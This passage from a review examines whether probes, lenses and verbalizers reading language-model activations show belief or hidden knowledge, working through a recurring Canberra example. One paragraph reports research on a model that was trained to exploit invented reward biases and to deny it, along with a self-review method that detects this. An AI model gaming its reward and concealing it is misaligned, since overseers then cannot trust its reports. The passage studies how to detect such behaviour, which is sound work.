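Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, in a role appropriate for belief. That role is hard to specify. If an edit makes a model treat the word "People" as singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", which is easy to check. Beliefs don't yield such simple predictions, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other aims. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive, but the two goals lead to opposite answers. A wrong answer about Canberra is therefore compatible with use, provided the model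 relied on the fact to produce it.

All four standards come in degrees. Humans aren't perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no cut-off above which a representation becomes a belief. The better a representation meets the standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If no representation in a model met them well, Herrmann and Levinstein think attributing beliefs to the model would probably not be useful.

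### Conditions for representing anything at all

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding asks more generally when activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Her three conditions are that the activations carry information about the property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the activations could misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and describes an experiment to test each one.

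For information, it is enough to find a successful probe. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the activation vector. The information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. A high error proves nothing, since a better probe might exist.

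To test use, a researcher applies a change $a$ to the vector that makes probes for the property less certain but hardly affects probes for any other property $Y$:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $g_Z$ and $g_Y$ are the probes, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The probes stand in for the unknown way later layers decode the vector, so Harding wants the condition to hold for every plausible probe and suggests preferring small, linear ones. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. If removing the information about number leaves the model split evenly between "is" and "are", it was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the change must have disturbed something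 else.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher similarly shifts the vector toward the correct value. If the output improves, the vector had misrepresented the property. Harding includes this condition because an account of representation should explain failures as well as successes. Correlation alone can't explain failures because, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out, a physical state needs something more before it can count as wrong. In the Canberra case, the middle layer already favours "true", so there is little to correct, and misrepresentation at that layer would poorly explain the wrong output.

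Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion with their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion with their own. Accuracy is slightly stricter, because a reading that was wrong every time would still carry full information. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in Harding's list.

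### Beliefs and isolated states

Harding's definition of use refers to one task at a time, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation much less general. The objection matters more for claims about belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

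One of his examples is depth perception. The visual system detects tiny differences between the images in the two eyes, and a person comes to believe that one dot is in front of another. The person can't report those differences or use them for anything else. Beliefs, by contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She can conclude that he is mistaken if she also believes that the rule belongs to English grammar, but not if her brain merely applies the rule when she understands speech.

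Like the eye's measurements, a truth direction might affect only one task, in this case the choice between the words "true" and "false". It would then pass Harding's test of use for that task. To pass Stich's test, the representation of Canberra as Australia's capital would also have to affect the model's answer to a traveller who asks where to go to see the country's parliament.

Stich also thought that people normally have conscious access to their beliefs, a criterion that is harder to apply to a model. A state can meet this criterion without being used in inference. A later blog essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who consciously judges that a rule holds but draws no conclusions from it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states people express in words meet such criteria imperfectly. So a representation can count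 as a belief without combining with all of the model's other representations, although one that combined with none of them would be a weak candidate.

### What knowledge adds

A belief can rest on good reasons and still be true only by luck, in which case it isn't knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives an eighth-century example. Thirsty travellers see a mirage of water, go to the spot, and happen to find water under a rock. They correctly believed there was water there, but they didn't know it.

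Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. The travellers fail this condition, since the mirage would have fooled them even if their belief had been false. Nozick added a second condition, that the person would still believe the claim if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that together the two conditions require belief to "track" the truth across situations similar to the actual one.

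If Australia's capital were Melbourne, the model's training text would have reflected that, and the model would presumably have learned "Melbourne". A memorised fact could therefore meet Nozick's sensitivity condition even if no prompt could now change the model's representation of it. Researchers can't retrain a model for every claim, so they put evidence into the prompt instead. This is an imperfect substitute, because a model that accepts anything in its prompt would change its representation after any false report, while a model with good grounds for its belief might rightly keep it despite weak contrary evidence.

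Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement. It implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were such a victim he would still believe he wasn't. A popular alternative is safety, which requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. For the Canberra example, safety suggests a different check, which is to test the same probe on similar statements. If it also gives 0.9 to "Toronto is the capital of Canada", the method that got Canberra right could easily have been wrong.

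For Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, which is a stricter requirement than the correlation Harding measures. (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is similarly strict about being in a position to know, which requires observations that put all probability on the correct hypothesis.) Dretske held that reliable processes convey information and so give knowledge even to frogs and rats, which can't justify anything. A model might then know a fact that it couldn't defend, but not through a bias toward words that often occur together, because that bias isn't a reliable process.

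### Applying the definitions to language models

Research on language models has often used a much lower standard. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that many studies count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", even if rewording the sentence might produce a different city. The paper adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and applies three of them to assess whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals.

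The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. One definition of knowledge requires a true belief, belief in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it. By that definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know by a second definition, which requires a true belief with a justification, because it gave a correct explanation when prompted. (Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to Nozick, who is better known for the sensitivity condition.) It also knew by a pragmatic definition, which requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right. The first verdict seems harsh, because people say that mammals don't lay eggs as a rule with exceptions, and hardly anyone believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

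Another definition counts a true belief as knowledge only if the model reached it by aiming at the truth. To test this, Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it. They mention Biran and colleagues, who discard any fact a model still gets right when a critical part of the question is missing. This filter would also catch a context-insensitive prior. The last definition counts whatever is in a model's store of knowledge as known. Fierro and colleagues recommend avoiding it because its simplest form counts anything the model says as knowledge.

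They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The most popular definition of knowledge among philosophers was aiming at the truth, which 62% of them and 57% of computer scientists agreed with. Only 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said language models know things now. Researchers who report that a model "knows" something should therefore say which standard it met.

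The accounts lead to different tests because each addresses a different way in which the Canberra reading could mislead:

| Possible fault in the reading | Standard it would violate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works out the answer itself | Information, with a plausible decoder | Compare the probe with controls |
| It changes with the wording or subject | Coherence, uniformity | Reword the statement and change the setting |
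| It is also high for similar falsehoods | Accuracy, safety, reliability | Try tempting false statements |
| It would be the same if the claim were false | Sensitivity | Add evidence for and against the claim |
| Later layers ignore it | Use | Change the activations and observe the output |
| It is cut off from related claims | Coherence, inferential integration | Check negations, consequences and inferences |

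### Objections to the standards

Some theories of belief don't require an internal representation. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute beliefs to models from their answers alone. They follow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answered "yes" to the first two counted as coherent if it also answered "yes" to the third. The models could be consistently coherent on such questions, though Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question answering gives a narrow view of belief.

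Hofweber and colleagues measure strength of belief from outputs too. They add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model might assent to a claim $p$, giving $as(p)$, do the same for dissent, $ds(p)$, and define

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.75.

Herrmann and Levinstein agree that belief in general doesn't require internal representations, since people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could scan a brain. They give two reasons for looking inside models: a model's behaviour is limited, and its internals are fully accessible. The first reason has become weaker. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes models that write code, run it, read the error and revise the code, which gives an observer much more behaviour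 to interpret.

For latent knowledge, however, outputs alone can't settle the question. Hofweber and colleagues say their measure fails for a model that lies, because it captures only the belief the answers reveal. In the Canberra case, it would give a high value without the mislabelled examples and a low one with them, and neither value shows what the model represented while it answered wrongly. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception, relies on other evidence, such as a training text that the model could not have learned to predict without taking in the fact. Such evidence is convincing when a researcher knows what the training required, but it doesn't show that the model used the fact in a particular answer.

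One could object that uniformity helps the interpreter but has nothing to do with belief. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about sums in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept most of this. They call the standard pragmatic and say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. They add that uniformity depends on the available methods. Poulis and colleagues found truth directions for sums deeper in the model than those for cities, so one fixed probe would fail. A theory that predicted the right layer for each kind of statement could make the decoding uniform again. Failing this standard is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks beliefs, but it is a good reason not to trust the probe on a new subject.

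The accuracy standard makes it harder to find a model's false beliefs. Suppose a model believed that Sydney was Australia's capital. A probe that correctly detected this belief would get a lower accuracy score, and a researcher who kept only the most accurate probes might discard it. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that interpretation needs a starting assumption. Someone learning an unknown language begins by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as rain, and only later works out what they are wrong about. Likewise, researchers can find a representation using easy questions and then use it to look for errors elsewhere. This works only if the representation stays the same on harder questions, so the reply depends on uniformity, the standard for which the evidence is weakest.

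### Change of belief over time

All four standards apply to beliefs held at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change, partly because philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs and partly because methods for measuring such change with probes are immature. They suggest that it may be fair to expect beliefs to stay somewhat stable within a single conversation. Hofweber and colleagues, however, think it is unclear what evidence is for a system that doesn't perceive the world, and conclude that rules for updating beliefs don't yet apply to language models.

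The standard rule for people is conditionalization. After learning evidence $E$, a person's new degree of belief in a claim should equal the old degree of belief in the claim given $E$:

$$P_1(p) = P_0(p \mid E)$$

Suppose a reading of 0.9 is the model's degree of belief that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the prompt then reports that the government has moved to Melbourne. If the model treats the report as 20 times more likely when Canberra is not the capital than when it is, the odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, and the reading to about 0.31. If the model treats the report as almost certainly fictional, the reading should barely move. So if the reading stays at 0.9, a researcher would have to know how credible the model finds the report before counting the result against the model's knowledge.

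## Checking that the answer comes from the model and not from the probe

A probe's reading of 0.9 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is evidence about a language model only if the answer came from the model. Researchers train the probe on correct answers, so it may have learned to compute them itself, using the model's activations only to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a model's vectors preserve its whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Researchers check for this by removing something the model could have contributed and testing whether the probe still succeeds.

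### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang gave probes a task that the model could not have learned. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018, by choosing one of 45 tags for each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. No model would pick this up from English text. A probe can get the tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

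$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could have achieved most of its score on the real tags by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

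A truth probe needs a control task with random labels that a probe could learn and apply to new statements. For example, a researcher could give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. If a probe learns these labels well, its accuracy on truth could also come from memorising which cities tend to appear in true statements. If each statement had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, so every probe would pass the control.

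The right control depends on which shortcut the probe might be using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when the researchers patch them into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffle labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

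Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although another experiment in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the vectors. A vector that identifies a word also determines whatever tag the researcher gave that word, so a high score on random tags may reflect how clearly the model represents words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how short a code for the labels can be when the vectors are known. This penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule, and researchers don't have to tune the probe first.

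### Untrained models and the text alone

A model with random weights has learned no facts, so a probe that succeeds on it must be relying on the words or on its own training. Hewitt and Liang tested a network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but processed context with random weights. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer's accuracy was barely higher than the random network's, but its selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the random network, which suggests that the probe relied much less on memorising words when it used the second layer. For statements about capitals, a probe on an untrained model should do no better than chance on new cities. If it does better, it can infer the answers from the wording of the statements.

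A more direct check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model. Rana ran this kind of check on the finding that a model's answer can usually be identified from its vector late in the network. A vector built from the question's spelling identified the model's answer in only 11% to 18% of cases, such as when a name sounded Japanese, so spelling explains little of the result.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were wrong. A linear probe separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Measuring how many words the conclusion shared with the premises gave 0.76, so wording accounts for a good part of the probe's score. However, the probe still reached 0.90 when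 the wrong conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the right ones in a different order, a difference that counting shared words can't detect.

The text-only control did even better when models wrote their own answers. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the model's internals. Villuri and colleagues conclude that earlier results of this kind can't show that a model knows more than it outputs.

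Researchers can also train the same probe on a different model given the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes features of the question, which any model could pick up, from states private to one model, such as whether it recalled the answer. This distinction matters more for a probe that predicts whether a particular model will answer correctly than for one that detects whether a statement is true, since any competent model should contain the information that Canberra is Australia's capital. In the logic experiment, a probe on another model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.99, but that is no reason to doubt that Qwen had also computed the answers.

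### Keeping test answers out of the training data

A probe trained on "Australia's capital is Canberra" could have learned the answer to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from its training label rather than from the model. Removing exact duplicates from the test set doesn't solve this, because the same fact can be worded differently. Rana kept all the questions about a given person, town or film together in either the training set or the test set. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 argument forms and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. They also chose which layer to read using only the training forms, since picking the best layer on the test set would inflate the score.

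Questions about marriage need even more care, because learning that Ann is married to Tom also reveals the answer to "Who is Tom married to?" In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) checked that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

The choice of wrong answers also affects what a probe learns. If researchers make up the wrong answers, the probe may learn which answers the model assigns high probability. If they use whatever the model produces, most right answers come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may only learn to distinguish the two kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, sampled more answers to each until they got a wrong one, and trained their probe on these right and wrong answers.

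### Correcting the logit lens

The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn the right answers from researchers, but it can misrepresent what a layer contains. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the most recent input word rather than a plausible next word. They also found that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

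A bias this large can make the model appear to change its answer between layers. If a lens always gives "true" too much probability in the middle layers, the probability it gives "true" for Canberra will fall toward the end of the network even if the later layers add nothing about Canberra.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adjusts the vector before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

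The constant $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates used at layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. Researchers fit both on ordinary text, without using correct answers, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. If a model always gave Sydney as Australia's capital, this training would push the lens toward "Sydney" too. The correction greatly reduced the bias and produced sensible predictions in early layers where the logit lens produced none.

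The lens may still compute part of the answer itself. A middle layer might encode only the country, with later layers looking up the capital. Because $A_\ell$ is trained to predict the final output, it could learn part of that lookup, and "Canberra" would then appear before the model had retrieved it. A tuned lens is therefore better evidence of which answer the model will give than of the exact layer where the model retrieves it.

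### Measuring hidden factual knowledge

Even a probe that passes these controls may find nothing that the model's outputs don't already reveal. Gekhman and colleagues compare the two with a single measure. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs made of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. With a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge is

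$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$K$ is the share of pairs that a score $S$ ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the candidates are two correct answers, "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT", and two wrong ones, "Sydney" and "Melbourne". That makes four pairs. With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

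| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Output scores | Ranked correctly? | Probe scores | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.30, 0.40 | No | 0.8, 0.7 | Yes |
| Canberra | Melbourne | 0.30, 0.10 | Yes | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes |
| Canberra, ACT | Sydney | 0.05, 0.40 | No | 0.6, 0.7 | No |
| Canberra, ACT | Melbourne | 0.05, 0.10 | No | 0.6, 0.2 | Yes |

$K$ is 1/4 for the outputs and 3/4 for the probe, so in this example the model has hidden knowledge. It does not have perfect knowledge, which requires all four pairs to be in the right order.

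The study used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess, and left out capital cities because there are only about 200. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, added the correct answer if it hadn't come up, and had another model grade the answers. They took the internal score from a linear probe and used three output scores: the model's probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

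The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best output score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

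One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one, so $K$ was 1. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every answer. $K$ measures whether the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it can be perfect even when the probe rates no answer as probably true.

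Ranking answers was also easier than picking the right one. A correct answer was among the 1,000 samples for 44% of questions, but the answer the probe ranked highest was correct for only 24%, compared with 21% for the model's ordinary answers.

The experiment only partly tests the definition, which covers every wording of a question and requires the probe to beat every possible output score. The study used one wording and three scores, none of them trained on marked answers. The probe was trained on 2,000 marked questions, so it could have picked up general features of correct answers, such as how specific they are. Training a classifier on the text of the same answers would help detect this. Comparing answers to the same question does prevent the probe from getting credit for recognising easy questions. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only small models and didn't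 check whether a model knew related facts.

### Where the gap disappears

Other studies find much less hidden knowledge. In a survey of earlier work, Rana notes that the gap is near zero on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and ARC, which covers school science. The figures come from Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained probes to choose the right option and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own:

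| Benchmark | Probe's gain, Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 points | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | +9.3 | +29.3 |

Park and colleagues call the gap widespread, which is fair for the last two rows but not for the first three. Part of the large gains may also come from the probes' training. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, and Llama chose that option too rarely. A probe trained on labeled BBQ questions can learn that this option is often right, even if Llama did not know it was right for any particular question.

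These results don't contradict *Inside-Out*. In multiple choice, the model sees the right answer and doesn't have to produce it. Rana's near misses, where a model failed an open question but picked the right option, suggest that difficulty producing the answer is common. Gekhman and colleagues' best output score also avoids this difficulty, because it comes from asking the model to check a given answer. For Llama, this score accounts for most of the difference between what the model could produce and what the probe could rank, leaving the gap of 14%.

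Villuri and colleagues found that most of the information their probe detected was already in the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B, the model that always answered "YES". The model's logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. This margin was higher for valid conclusions but positive for invalid ones too, so the model never answered "NO". Raising the margin required for a "YES" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

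A bias like this can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. But it could explain many simpler reports that a model "knows" what it doesn't output, including any that compare a probe only with the word the model outputs. In the Canberra case, researchers should check the final logits before concluding that the middle layers hold hidden knowledge. If "true" has a lower logit than "false" only because the prompt has raised the logit for "false" on every statement, the final layer still separates true statements from false ones.

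Comparing the probe with the margin can also show that nothing is hidden. Villuri and colleagues described an ant moving around a grid and asked models whether it ended at a given position. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the internals contained information that the margin missed. On long paths, which the models could not follow without writing out the steps, neither did much better than chance.

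### Recall or truth

A probe can also succeed by detecting that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mostly reveal this recall. In their example, a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps it complete a sentence about where he studied, but may also lead it to output that he was born there.

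They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual questions. To sort the wrong answers into two kinds, they blocked attention from the subject's name, such as "Barack Obama", to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject. Otherwise they counted it as unassociated, meaning the model was more or less making something up.

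Probes on Llama's last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. In Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. Similarly, after training to decline questions, Llama refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly they depended on the subject, which builds in part of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors. They acknowledge this, and point out that changing the vectors directly, without blocking attention, gave similar results. Their last-token probes still scored 0.69, well above chance, and used only the final layer, so earlier layers might carry a clearer signal.

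The probe could also be detecting belief. If Llama believes that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe for belief should score that answer like a true one. To distinguish recall from belief, researchers need claims that a model strongly associates with a subject but rejects when asked. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may be such a claim for many models. A probe that detects recall should score it highly, and a probe that detects belief should not.

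### Descriptions of activations in words

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model, called a verbalizer, which receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A verbalizer is far more powerful than a linear probe and has already learned a great deal in training, so it has more ways to produce an answer without getting it from the activations.

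In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that use a language model, the verbalizer, to describe activations in words. Patchscopes copies a vector from one run of a model into another run whose prompt asks about it. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% with Llama activations, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. A verbalizer given only the original text matched LIT's average. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most questions. A correct description may therefore show only that the activations preserve the prompt.

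For a stricter test, the researchers trained the first model on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer couldn't have learned in its own training. When the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by each name, LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the names, accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and facts were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on every question, although the first model had learned the facts. When they instead trained only the verbalizer on the made-up facts, it gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time from the activations of a model that had never encountered those facts. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but none can reflect knowledge in the first model.

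This is strong evidence against trusting these two methods when they describe a fact the verbalizer could already know. It shows only that the methods failed to extract the information, which the activations may still have contained.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success by letting the model review itself. Their model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in its training reward and to deny doing so. They added a small set of weights that they could switch on after the model had answered, and trained these weights to produce an honest review. The best version flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and cleared 95.3% of the others. The original Llama, which had no knowledge of the invented biases, flagged 46.1% of the affected answers from the text alone.

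That comparison is not quite fair, because the original Llama had no training in writing such reviews. The content of the reviews is more convincing evidence. One explained that the model had added a country's population because its reward favoured such details, which an outsider would have had little reason to guess. But the extra weights are part of the model that learned the biases, and in the best version they reprocess the whole answer. The review may therefore draw on knowledge in the model's weights without showing that this knowledge was active when the model wrote its answer.

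### Information without belief

Suppose the Canberra reading passes every control: the probe is selective, it fails on an untrained model, the answer can't be predicted from the text alone, and the probe's training data included no facts about Australia. The layer then contains information, learned by the model, that separates this statement from the false ones in the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes further, treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property the researcher had in mind.

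Passing these controls does not show that a probe detects truth. The model might only have learned that "Canberra" and "Australia" often occur together. It learns such associations in training, so an untrained network lacks them, and they extend to cities the probe has never encountered. A probe that detected them would pass the same controls, as long as the false statements paired cities with the wrong countries.

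Even a genuine signal for the right answer would not settle what the model believes, since probes were able to recover both the right answer and Bob's wrong answer from the quirky models.

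## Robustness across wordings, subjects and conversations

A robustness test holds a fact fixed, varies something that doesn't affect its truth, and measures how much the reading changes. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of the prompt's wording or language, or who is speaking. If a reading of 0.9 for this claim reflects the model's belief, it should hardly change when these details do. Researchers also try a probe trained on one subject, such as cities, on another subject, which tests Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

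### Five paraphrases of one claim

Suppose a probe gives the following readings for five wordings of the claim, and for the same wordings with Sydney in place of Canberra (the numbers are invented):

| Wording | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| "… is the capital of Australia" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "The capital of Australia is …" | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| "Australia's capital is …" | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| "… serves as Australia's capital city" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
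| "Australia has its capital in …" | 0.42 | 0.05 |

A simple agreement rate is the share of pairs of wordings that fall on the same side of 0.5. Four of the five Canberra readings are above 0.5. Those four form 6 agreeing pairs, out of 10 pairs in all:

$$A = \frac{\binom{4}{2} + \binom{1}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = \frac{6 + 0}{10} = 0.6$$

The variance measures how widely the readings $r_i$ spread around their average $\bar r$, which is 0.78 here:

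$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2 = 0.034$$

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.18. The agreement rate depends on the cut-off, and would be perfect in this example with a cut-off of 0.4. The variance needs no cut-off, but it is the same for a fall from 0.98 to 0.62 as for a fall from 0.68 to 0.32, although only the second would change the conclusion about what the model believes.

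The Sydney column matters as much as either measure, because a probe that gave 0.9 to every claim about a capital, whether true or false, would have perfect agreement and no variance. The column also explains the odd reading in the last row. That wording lowers both readings, but Canberra still scores well above Sydney, so the probe distinguishes the two claims and only its scale has shifted.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, found that most of the movement inside models is of this harmless kind. They gave 16 models 4,411 factual questions and mathematics problems, both in their original form and with changes to wording, format, context or language. For each item they took the vector just before the answer begins, subtracted the shift common to all items, and measured its remaining distance from the original vector. The common shift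 accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement in the cases they analysed.

They then divided the remaining distance by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If $\bar d$ is the result, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, an item's stability is

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar d}$$

A stability of 0.5 means that rephrasing a question moves its vector as far as replacing it with a different question typically would. Average stability for factual questions was below 0.5 in nine of the 16 models.

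Stability predicted accuracy when the researchers asked questions in a new way. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, it then got 84% of the more stable ones right and 66% of the less stable ones. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The measure does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a false answer could score as well as a true one. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* that beliefs a probe rated equally strong could differ in how well they held up beside the model's other beliefs, and that the less stable ones usually changed more when a user challenged them.

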